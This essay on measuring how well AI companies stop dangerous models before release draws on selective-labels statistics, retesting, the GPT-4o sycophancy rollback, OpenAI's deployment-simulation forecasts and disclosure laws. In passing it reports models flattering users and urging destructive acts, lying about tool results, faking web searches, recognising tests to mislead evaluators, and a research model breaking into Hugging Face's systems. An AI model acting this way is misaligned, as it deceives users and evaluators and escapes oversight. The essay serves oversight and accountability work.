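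Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues studied bail decisions in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), partly by using the near-random assignment of cases to judges. In one simulation, an algorithm reduced crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. If that is right, judges were releasing many high-risk defendants and jailing many low-risk ones. The researchers warned that judges may care about things the algorithm doesn't predict, such as violent crime in particular or racial inequality, although both also fell in their simulations. An AI company could similarly look bad at gatekeeping if it stopped a model for a good reason that outsiders weren't measuring.

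With enough judges, researchers can also estimate what would happen if a court released everyone. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, used New York City's bail judges to correct for the missing outcomes. No judge releases nearly everyone, so researchers extend the trend across judges to estimate the misconduct rate for all defendants. In the example, reoffenders rise from 80 to 150 as releases rise from 700 to 900, so a straight line gives 185 at 1,000 releases. The strict judge would then have jailed 105 of the 185, or 57%. This figure depends on the trend staying linear beyond 900 releases, where there are no data.

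AI gatekeeping doesn't meet the conditions that *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (Chen, Li and Mao, 2023) sets out for these methods. The decision-makers must differ in strictness, and the assignment of cases to them must have nothing to do with the cases' hidden features. Each AI company decides only on its own models, so if Anthropic stops more models than Google, it may be stricter or it may have built more dangerous models. There are also far fewer AI models than bail cases. Even when the conditions hold, an exact answer requires a further assumption that Chen and colleagues consider too strong for many uses, so they also derive bounds on the answer.

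This test also requires that every kind of model have some chance of release. If all companies would stop a model that could design a new pathogen, no release can show whether they were right. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018), by De-Arteaga and colleagues, proposes filling such gaps by assuming that experts are correct when they consistently agree. That may be reasonable for experienced professionals who see many similar cases, but for AI companies it would assume what outsiders want to check.

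Lenders are in a more similar position, because a bank may have only its own decisions to learn from. Banks try to infer how rejected applicants would have repaid by looking at approved borrowers with similar incomes and credit histories, which is called reject inference. This works if the bank's records include everything that affected its decisions. But suppose loan officers rejected people who seemed evasive and didn't record the reason. The approved borrowers would then be more reliable than rejected applicants who look the same on paper, so the bank would underestimate how many rejected applicants would have defaulted. The bank couldn't discover this mistake by collecting more data on approved borrowers.

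A bank can check its guess by lending to some applicants it would normally reject and accepting the losses. An AI company can't responsibly release a model it thinks is dangerous to find out whether it's right, but it can let someone else test the model.

### Retesting stopped models

Medical researchers have a standard way to use a small number of such checks. Suppose 500 people have a scan for cancer and 100 scans are positive. Doctors biopsy all 100 and find cancer in 50. They also biopsy a random 40 of the 400 people with clear scans and find cancer in two, or 5%. At that rate, about 20 of the 400 have cancer, so the scan probably caught only 50 of about 70 cancers, or 71%. Counting only the people who had biopsies would give 50 of 52, or 96%.

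Statisticians call this error verification bias. In 1983, Colin Begg and Robert Greenes published the correction, which uses the results for patients doctors checked to estimate the results for those they didn't, separately for positive and clear scans. Alonzo explains why this works in a review in *REVSTAT*. If only the scan result affects who gets a biopsy, the cancer rate among checked patients with clear scans is a fair estimate for all patients with clear scans, even though the scan's apparent sensitivity is badly wrong.

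The same correction works for AI models. Suppose a company considers 100 candidates, releases 80 and stops 20, with no repairs. Four of the released models prove dangerous. An independent tester picks five of the stopped models at random and finds that three are dangerous. Applying that rate to all 20 stopped models suggests that 12 are dangerous, which gives the following estimates.

| | Dangerous | Acceptable | Total |
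|---|---|---|---|
| Released | 4 | 76 | 80 |
| Stopped (estimated from five retests) | 12 | 8 | 20 |
| All candidates | 16 | 84 | 100 |

The company caught an estimated 12 of 16 dangerous models, a sensitivity of 75%. It stopped eight of 84 acceptable ones, a false-alarm rate of about 10%. Pooling only the 85 models with known results would have given three catches out of seven dangerous models, or 43%. The uncorrected figure is too low here and too high in the cancer example because the public mostly checks the models companies release, while doctors mostly check the patients their test flags.

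Five retests leave a lot of uncertainty. With three dangerous models in a random five, the 95% range for the number of dangerous models among all 20 is 4 to 18. Sensitivity could therefore be from 50% to 82%, and the false-alarm rate from 3% to 17%. Without any retests, sensitivity could have been from 0% to 83%, so checking five models mainly raises the bottom of the range. If the tester had checked ten and found six dangerous, the sensitivity estimate would still be 75%, but the range would shrink to 64% to 80%.

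The tester, not the company, has to choose the five models to retest. *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, an article in a BMJ journal, notes that Begg and Greenes's correction assumes that only the test result decides who gets checked. A company that offered its five most alarming models would make its stops look better justified than they were. Even those retests would have some value, because with three confirmed catches and two confirmed false alarms, sensitivity must be between 43% and 82%, no matter how the models were chosen.

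Any dangerous releases that nobody had noticed would lower the estimate, to 60% if there were four of them.

The biggest difference from medicine is that AI testers have nothing as reliable as a biopsy. If the second tester runs the same kind of evaluation as the company, both may miss the same dangers or raise the same false alarms. A more thorough test won't always give a clear answer, since Anthropic's long laboratory trial of biological risk produced ambiguous results. Retests are likely to be more convincing for faults that a tester can demonstrate directly, such as a model breaking into a secured computer or lying about completed work.

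### What an absence of disasters shows

AI companies can point out that most of their releases haven't led to a known catastrophe. How reassuring that is depends on the number of releases. If each has the same chance *p* of causing an incident, independently of the others, the chance of *n* releases without one is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the value at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

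$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 40 clean releases, the limit is about 3/40, or 7.5% per release (the exact figure is 7.2%). A company would need about 300 clean releases to lower the limit to 1%, which would still be a high chance of catastrophe.

The limit applies to visible incidents, and a dangerous model may never cause one. Suppose all 40 models were dangerous, and each had a 5% chance of leading to a visible disaster. A company that missed the danger in every one would still have a 13% chance of a clean record. A clean record, like a low share of dangerous models among those released, may also mean only that the company built safe models.

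Successive releases by one company also aren't independent. They often share training data, methods, safeguards and evaluations, so a blind spot that affects one probably affects the next. If the 40 releases were versions of five underlying models, and all versions of a model had the same faults, there would be only five independent trials, and the upper limit would be about 45%. Past releases are also weaker evidence about a new model that can do things its predecessors couldn't.

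Some harm takes time to appear. Someone who gets a model's help with a biological weapon might need months of laboratory work to use that help, and by then the company may have released several more models. Other harm may never be traced to a model. A hacker has no reason to tell investigators which AI system found a weakness, and a person who becomes emotionally dependent on a chatbot may not see it as a problem. Researchers could limit the problem of delay by counting only models that have been in use for, say, a year, but they would have fewer models to count.

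### A bad update that passed its tests

One fault in a released model became obvious within days. On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. VentureBeat (2025) described widespread reports that it had supported delusions and destructive ideas. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday.

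*Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes OpenAI's testing before the launch. The update did well in the company's standard evaluations, and the small group of users who tried it in a comparison test seemed to like it. But none of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy, although OpenAI had research under way on related problems. The expert testers who talk to each new model hadn't named sycophancy as a problem. Some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, and some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

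OpenAI chose the good results over the testers' impressions and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call". Both kinds of failure described at the start of this reference contributed, since the formal tests didn't measure the fault and the testers' vague warning didn't change the decision.

The users' approval was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thinks probably made the model more agreeable. It then used similar ratings and preferences to help decide whether to launch. People who enjoy flattery would reward it both in training and in the pre-launch test, so the test was poorly suited to catching it.

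The public heard about the doubts of OpenAI's testers only because the update failed, so this case is not enough to conclude that OpenAI should always listen to their instincts. To judge those instincts, an outsider would also need to know how often testers had felt uneasy about a model that turned out fine. If OpenAI had held the update back, the public would have seen no failure, and nobody could have confirmed that the testers were right.

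The withdrawal led OpenAI to promise that it would treat deception, unreliability and similar faults as reasons to block a launch, even when it couldn't measure them precisely. Until then, its launch-blocking safety tests had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and it had used tests of deception mainly to track progress. Outsiders can partly check whether OpenAI keeps this promise. Its decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra in 2026 is consistent with the promise, but one case can't show that the promise was the reason.

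The GPT-4o update is hard to place in a table of dangerous and acceptable models because OpenAI had no stated limit for sycophancy that the update could exceed. It was one of several updates to a model already on sale, and OpenAI didn't announce it in advance because it expected the change to be subtle. A count of only major launches would therefore leave out one of the clearest known failures of pre-release testing.

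### Forecasts that OpenAI checked after release

OpenAI has since tried to predict more systematically how a model will behave once people use it. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details and deleted the last answer. The candidate model then wrote a new answer, and another AI model graded it for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of bad answers was the forecast. After release, the team repeated the measurement on the new model's real conversations. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations and four releases, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.4 in March 2026.

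OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a true rate of 10 would be about 7 or 15. Some forecasts were much less accurate. The table gives examples for GPT-5.4, which followed GPT-5.2, as rates per 100,000 answers.

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
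|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about what its tools did | 65 | 198 | 207 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25 | 16 | 16 |
| Hateful content | 18 | 25 | 39 |
| Presenting facts it had made up | 268 | 127 | 322 |
| Using a web browser as a calculator while pretending to search | 11 | 1.7 | 35 |

The method correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about its tools roughly three times as often as GPT-5.2. It also predicted that the calculator trick would nearly disappear, but the trick became three times as common. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulation and the real product, which they expect they can fix.

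The study also tested the evaluations that OpenAI already used in system cards and launch decisions. They consist of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave. In 13 cases, the real rate of some forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next. The simulation correctly predicted the direction in 12 of these cases, while the older tests did so in seven, about what chance would give. Three of the older tests' six failures involved extremist content, which they never elicited from any of the models. These tests may still be good at finding how a model fails on difficult prompts, which is what OpenAI designed them for, but they did poorly at predicting whether ordinary use would get safer.

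The simple guess that GPT-5.4 would behave exactly like GPT-5.2 was closer than the simulation in nine of 20 categories and slightly better on average by the researchers' main measure. Nine of the 20 rates changed by a factor of less than 1.5, and the simulation beat the simple guess in eight of the other 11. The stability of so many rates is a reason not to treat GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 as independent trials.

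OpenAI registered its first forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4 came out. But the team improved the method after the release, and the published forecasts come from the improved version, which it registered on 20 April, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real results. Registering first protected the published forecasts from hindsight, but they weren't available when OpenAI decided to release the model. The original forecasts did better than the older tests in seven of nine comparable categories, though that advantage could easily have been luck. The team also corrected errors after seeing the results, and both corrections made its method look less impressive.

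The researchers could examine hundreds of thousands of conversations for each release, so they could learn much more about common faults than anyone can about disasters. They found no new kind of misaligned behaviour in about 700,000 conversations with GPT-5.4. If one appearance were enough for them to detect a new kind, the 3/*n* rule would put the upper limit on its frequency at about one in 230,000 conversations. They used a more cautious limit of about one in 35,000 because they assumed they would reliably detect a behaviour only if it appeared at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten unknown kinds.

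A simulation of a million conversations will usually miss rarer dangers, since a failure that happens once in ten million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing. The main study also left out business customers, developers who build on the models, and conversations with attached files, so it provides little evidence about professional hackers or unsupervised agents. The graders often relied on the model's written reasoning to recognise deception, which would be a problem with Astra because its reasoning reveals less.

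The simulation does reduce one weakness of ordinary tests, which is that models can recognize them. When the researchers asked GPT-5.2 whether a conversation was a test, it classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of simulated ones as tests, compared with at least 98.9% for each group of conventional tests. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test should therefore be less likely to mislead evaluators in a simulation.

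Outsiders can use a weaker version of this method with public data. The researchers replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. Their estimates were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data, and correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 64% of comparisons. That may be accurate enough to notice a large change, but not to check whether a model stays within a precise limit.

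In principle, a company could also replay conversations through a model it had blocked from release and estimate how the model would have behaved in ordinary use. That would supply some of the missing outcomes without exposing anyone to the model. But OpenAI has so far compared its forecasts with real use only for models it released. The forecasts could be less accurate for a model with faults serious enough to block its release, and OpenAI can't check that against real use without releasing such a model.

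## Which disclosures would make gatekeeping measurable

Seven disclosures would let outsiders estimate a company's sensitivity and false-alarm rate within a useful range. Companies already have most of this information.

The table uses the earlier example of the company with 25 candidates and adds one disclosure at a time. At first, outsiders can see only the 20 released models, one of which they have found to be dangerous. The example's details are invented, and the ranges assume that the company's disclosures are truthful.

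| Disclosure added | What outsiders learn | Share of dangerous models caught | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The company released 20 models, one of them dangerous | 0% to nearly 100% | 0% to nearly 100% |
| Number of candidates that reached final evaluation | There were 25 | 0–96% | 0–100% |
| Tests, thresholds and planned release dates, lodged beforehand | The company didn't change them later | No change | No change |
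| Outcome and reason for every candidate | Test results led to five stops and four repairs | 0–90% | 0–25% |
| Results before and after repair | Two of the four repaired models had been dangerous | 67–88% | 0–23% |
| Cases where leadership overrode the evaluation | Evaluators had warned about the dangerous release | No change | No change |
| Independent retests of randomly chosen models | Of two stopped models, one is dangerous and one acceptable | 75–86% | 6–19% |
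| Incidents traced to each model | A second released model was dangerous | 60–75% | 6–20% |

When this example first appeared, knowing the number of candidates was enough for outsiders to work out that sensitivity was at most 83%, but only because the company had repaired nothing. If outsiders know nothing about repairs, the other 19 released models might all have been dangerous before being repaired, and the company could have caught 24 of 25 dangerous models.

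The results before and after repair make the biggest difference, raising the bottom of the range from zero to 67%. They show that the company caught at least two dangerous models and missed one, whatever was wrong with the five it stopped. But these are the company's own results. If the independent retests had come first, they would have raised the bottom from zero to 50% without relying on the company's tests.

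The tester should also recheck some released models, because every range in the table depends on knowing how many dangerous ones got through. In the last row, an incident exposes a second dangerous release, and the estimate of the company's sensitivity falls. To trace an incident to a release, a company needs records of which version was running and what it did. The EU's voluntary AI safety code, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025), warns that such information may be lost or overwritten by the time a company learns of a serious incident.

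Two of the disclosures leave the range unchanged but are still useful. Filing tests and thresholds beforehand prevents a company from quietly changing them after seeing the results, as many medical researchers did with their primary outcomes. Disclosing a planned release date would let outsiders calculate how long a delay lasted, which nobody outside OpenAI could do for Astra.

A company that wants to keep these plans secret can publish a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters calculated from the document. Nobody can work backwards from the string to the document, but changing even a comma gives a different string. When the company later publishes the document, anyone can recalculate the hash and check that it matches. The company should add random text to the document before hashing it, since a rival could otherwise hash copies with every likely release date until one matched.

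A hash proves only that a document existed by a certain date. A company could lodge hashes of three sets of thresholds and later reveal only the set its model had passed. To prevent this, it should lodge the hash of one document per candidate and reveal all the documents by a fixed deadline. Even if the company never explained a hash, outsiders would know that a candidate existed, so the case would be censored rather than truncated.

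Disclosing when leadership overrode evaluators shows which part of gatekeeping failed. In the example, evaluators had warned about the dangerous release, so better tests wouldn't have helped. Without that disclosure, outsiders would probably have blamed the tests. The company should record the evaluators' recommendation in writing before leadership decides, though informal doubts, like those of OpenAI's testers about the GPT-4o update, could still go unrecorded.

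### Which versions count as candidates

All of these figures depend on what a company counts as a candidate. If every saved snapshot counted, the company could report hundreds of stops a year by discarding routine ones. If only versions that leadership formally considered counted, the company could drop a bad model before that review and report no stop.

Current law leaves much of this choice to companies. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) requires a new report when a company deploys a "substantially modified" version of a model, but each large developer describes in its own safety framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial.

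A better rule would use events that leave a dated record. A version would become a candidate as soon as any of these happened:

- the company began the evaluations it uses for release decisions;
- an outside organisation began testing it before a possible release;
- the company set a release date or offered the version to a customer;
- users received it, even as a minor update.

A version would stay on the list whatever happened to it afterwards. The list would also group versions of the same model into families, so that outsiders could count both versions and families. The 25 candidates in the example are best understood as families. Each of the four repaired families must have had at least two versions, one before the repair and one after, so the company evaluated at least 29 versions and at least nine of them failed.

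If companies reported results for each version they tested, as well as for each model family, outsiders could see repeated attempts to pass a test. Suppose a company tests ten versions of one model and releases the tenth, the only one that passes. A count by family would record one repaired model and leave out the nine failed versions. With a count by version, outsiders would know to ask whether the tenth version was safer or had passed by chance.

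This rule would settle most of the disputed cases. The early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 would count as a stopped version in a repaired family because an outside organisation had tested it. The GPT-4o update and Google's new version of Deep Think would count because users received them. GPT-6.1 Astra would count as a stopped version, but the outcome for its family would depend on whether GPT-6.2 was a corrected copy.

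Models that a company builds only for its own use would need a separate list, since there is no release decision to judge. The OpenAI research model that broke into Hugging Face's systems would belong on that list. Without it, a company could avoid reporting a failed candidate by calling it a research model.

A company could also run informal tests before the official ones and drop any model that did badly. Some of this would be good practice, because faults are easier to fix early. But it would make the official record look better than it should, just as a drug approval record does when a researcher counts only formal refusals and leaves out withdrawn applications. Companies should also report how many large training runs never produced a candidate, with a brief reason for each.

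An auditor could check that number against the company's computing records. Samwald and colleagues already ask companies to run lighter evaluations at set points during a model's development and to explain in their safety frameworks how they chose those points. If a model did badly on one and then disappeared, the auditor could ask why.

### What companies must report now

None of the main laws and company policies on frontier AI requires a company to publish how many models it has stopped. The American laws include SB 53 and the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), which contains the final version of the RAISE Act. In the EU, the European Commission's *Article 52* sets out the AI Act's duty to notify the authorities of very large models, and the code of practice adds detailed reports. The company policies are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) and OpenAI's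 *Frontier Governance Framework*.

| Law or policy | Does it cover models never released? | Who sees the reports? | Could anyone count stops? |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Only in assessments of risk from internal use | The public for deployed models, a state office for internal use | No |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Same as SB 53 | The public for deployed models, a state office for internal use | No, but the office can consider new reporting rules |
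| AI Act notification | Probably some, if training uses enough computing power | The European Commission | The Commission could partly work it out |
| EU code of practice | Mostly not | The EU's AI Office | Not from the reports alone |
| Anthropic's policy | Some models used internally | The public, with redactions | No |
| OpenAI's framework | Some models used internally | The public at launch, and regulators | No |

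#### California and New York

The California Legislature defined deployment as making a model available to a third party to use, modify or copy, and excluded access given mainly for development or evaluation. A restricted release like that of Claude Mythos Preview would therefore count as deployment and require a public report, but a model that only outside evaluators had seen would not. Large developers must also send summaries to California's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. An abandoned model would appear in these summaries only if the company had assessed the risk of using it internally.

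The public can't request these summaries under California's public records law. From 2027 the office will publish an annual report, but it will cover only safety incidents and won't name companies. A test result that stops a model's release will often not qualify as an incident. For example, METR points out that deceptive behaviour doesn't count if it occurs in a test designed to elicit it.

SB 53 makes voluntary disclosures more believable because it forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a company manages catastrophic risk. A company that published a false count of its stopped models could break this rule, unless the mistake was reasonable and made in good faith. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, about as much revenue as Anthropic took in every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026.

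New York's law is similar but easier to extend. The governor signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will receive the confidential summaries. The law's text, as published by the New York State Senate, lets this office make rules and consider further reporting or publication requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could probably use that power to require a list of candidates without a new law. Its annual reports, which begin in 2028, may also include any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models.

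#### The European Union

The AI Act comes closest to creating a list of models before anyone knows how they will turn out. A company must notify the Commission within two weeks of a general-purpose model reaching the threshold for high-impact capabilities, or of learning that the model will reach it. The Act presumes a model has reached the threshold if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable* therefore concludes that companies should estimate the total before starting a large training run. Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) notes that a notification may be due before training is complete.

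A model that later fails its safety tests could therefore already be on file with the European Commission. The Commission could compare the notifications it receives with the reports companies submit when models go on sale. If a notified model still had no report a year later, the company must have delayed it, abandoned it, kept it for internal use, or released it without the promised report. The Commission would have to ask the company which of these had happened.

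It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that never goes on sale. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) quotes the Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A company might argue that an abandoned model never left that stage. The European Commission seems to take a broader view, since it tells companies in its *General FAQ* to notify it when they are developing a model with systemic risk.

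Notifications would also give only a rough count of candidates, because one training run can lead to several. If GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 came from the same run, one notification might cover both. The public would see even less, because although the Commission must publish a list of these very large models, it also has to protect trade secrets and may leave out models that companies haven't announced.

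A company that signs the code of practice agrees to proceed with a model only if it has judged the risks acceptable, and otherwise to withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary. But the company must send the AI Office its full report before it puts a model on the market, so it normally sends no report on a model it abandons.

For models that go on sale, the code asks for much of what outsiders would want. The company must provide all evaluation results relevant to understanding the risks, compare scores across versions and describe how it decided to proceed. It must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. These reports could be very good evidence about repairs if the company includes the versions that failed. But companies file documents through a confidential system, according to the European Commission, so most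 of that evidence would stay with the AI Office.

#### Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic promises a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all of its public models and any internal ones that could pose significantly greater risks than the models in earlier reports, either by acting against their developers' intentions or by automating research. If the company finds that an internal model poses much greater risks of these kinds than any it has publicly analysed, it must publish an analysis within 30 days. This improves on reporting only at launch. But the policy doesn't cover a model that fails its tests before staff begin using it, so Anthropic wouldn't have to report another case like the early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.

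About once a year, Anthropic also commissions a third-party review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review doesn't assess whether decisions turned out well. The reviewer could easily check a list of candidates, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to keep one.

OpenAI's framework covers models the company has deployed externally. It also covers some internal models, but only for the risk that they might get around human oversight. If a model's remaining risk is too high, OpenAI promises not to deploy it without further safeguards. The company publishes its assessments when it launches a model, so it apparently did not have to publish a report on GPT-6.1 Astra.

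### Proposed reporting standards

Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, argue that companies should publish results both with and without safeguards, because either set alone can mislead. Readers need the first to judge how safe the model is for users and the second to judge how dangerous it was originally. If companies followed this advice, outsiders could count some of the dangerous models that gatekeeping had made safe.

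STREAM, a reporting standard for evaluations of chemical and biological risks, asks companies to describe their tests in enough detail for outsiders to judge them. These descriptions would help show whether a test can detect danger, the first of the five meanings of "effective" set out at the start. Evaluation Cards, a proposed format for documenting AI evaluations, identifies unreported evaluations as a risk in its own right. But if companies apply these standards only to models they release, outsiders would still not know how many models had been stopped, even if every report were excellent.

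### Objections

#### Trade secrets

Disclosing the number of candidates would reveal almost nothing about how a company trains its models. A list of outcomes and planned dates is more sensitive, because it shows how many products the company is developing and which ones have failed. A rival that learned within days that a flagship model had been dropped could bring forward its own launch. Waiting a year to publish the list would remove most of the rival's advantage.

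Existing rules deal with secrets in longer documents. Under SB 53, a company may redact trade secrets from its public reports, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can and keep the full text for five years. Anthropic requires outside review when a heavily redacted Risk Report covers a model that could automate AI research. The reviewers see nearly all of the report and comment publicly on whether the redactions are reasonable. A similar reviewer could check a company's list of candidates.

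#### Information that helps attackers

Someone might learn how to misuse a model from a detailed account of a failed safety test. Even from a short account, thieves could learn that a company has a powerful hacking model on its servers. The company should publish only the type of risk and whether the model exceeded the limit, and send the details to a government body able to protect them. OpenAI and Anthropic have already accepted some of this danger by announcing the hacking abilities of models they were still withholding.

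Independent retests create a further risk because they give more people access to a dangerous model, but the tester doesn't need a copy. For released models, Samwald and colleagues allow companies to provide access on the company's own premises or hardware. They also ask companies to let outside evaluators examine the version with the fewest safeguards, and normally forbid companies to delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. A tester could examine stopped models under similar conditions, with a longer delay where publication would be dangerous.

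#### Punishing honest companies

A company that reports five stops may get worse headlines than one that reports none, even if the second company's tests are useless. If only careful companies publish their figures, customers and investors may punish them for it. A public count of failures could also make safety worse by adding to the pressure, which Karnofsky described, to conclude that models lack dangerous abilities.

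These dangers are a good reason to make the rules compulsory and identical for all large developers. Reports should always show the number of stops beside the number of candidates and any retest results, so that readers can't easily treat a low number of stops as proof of safety. Samwald and colleagues state that reporting a serious incident isn't an admission of wrongdoing, and regulators could say the same about reporting a stop.

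Companies sometimes publish their own failures. In October 2024 Anthropic listed several ways it had fallen short of its safety policy. It had finished one round of evaluations three days late, and some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. Anthropic judged that none of these lapses posed more than a minimal risk, so the episode doesn't show that it would be equally open about a serious one.

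#### Confidential or combined reports

A regulator could let companies file their lists confidentially. This would be easy to start, since California already has a confidential channel for reports on internal use. Officials could then compare companies, question unusual results and choose which models to retest. But as the FDA's unpublished refusals showed, a confidential list helps outsiders only if the regulator has to publish something from it.

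Publishing one total for the whole industry would protect individual companies, but it could hide the most important differences between them. Suppose five companies together report 150 candidates and 15 stops. They might each have stopped three models, or one might have stopped 15 and the others none. With only two companies, the total wouldn't keep their figures secret from each other, because each could subtract its own.

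The best compromise is probably for companies to file full lists with a regulator promptly, and for the regulator to publish each company's figures once a year. The regulator could withhold details of individual models for longer. A fixed publication date would avoid the gaps that made the FDA's letters hard to count.

### Which disclosures to ask for first

The ranking below weighs what each disclosure reveals against what it costs. It is a judgement, and the order in the middle is debatable.

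| Rank | Disclosure | What it reveals | What it costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Number of candidates | The total needed to calculate any rate | Almost nothing, once there is a common definition |
| 2 | Outcome and reason for every candidate | Which models the company stopped, repaired or dropped for business reasons | Little work, but some commercial secrecy |
| 3 | Results before and after repair | Dangerous models that gatekeeping made safe | Little extra testing, but sensitive details |
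| 4 | Tests, thresholds and dates lodged beforehand | Whether the company changed its standards later | Very little if it uses a hash |
| 5 | Independent retests | Whether stops and releases were justified | Expert time, secure access and months of work |
| 6 | Leadership overrides | Whether the tests or the managers failed | Little work, but strong resistance from executives |
| 7 | Incidents traced to models | Dangers that every test missed | Long investigations that may find no clear cause |

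Retests rank fifth because good testers are scarce and a thorough test can take months. They would otherwise rank first, because they are the only item on the list that directly checks the company's judgement of its stopped models. A regulator that can arrange only a few should use most of them on stopped models, since outsiders can often test released ones themselves.

The order also reflects how much each disclosure depends on the others. Retesting five stopped models is much less informative if nobody knows whether the company stopped five or 50, and a tester can't choose at random from an incomplete list. The first two disclosures solve both problems and require little more than a spreadsheet. New York's new office could start by asking for it when the RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027.
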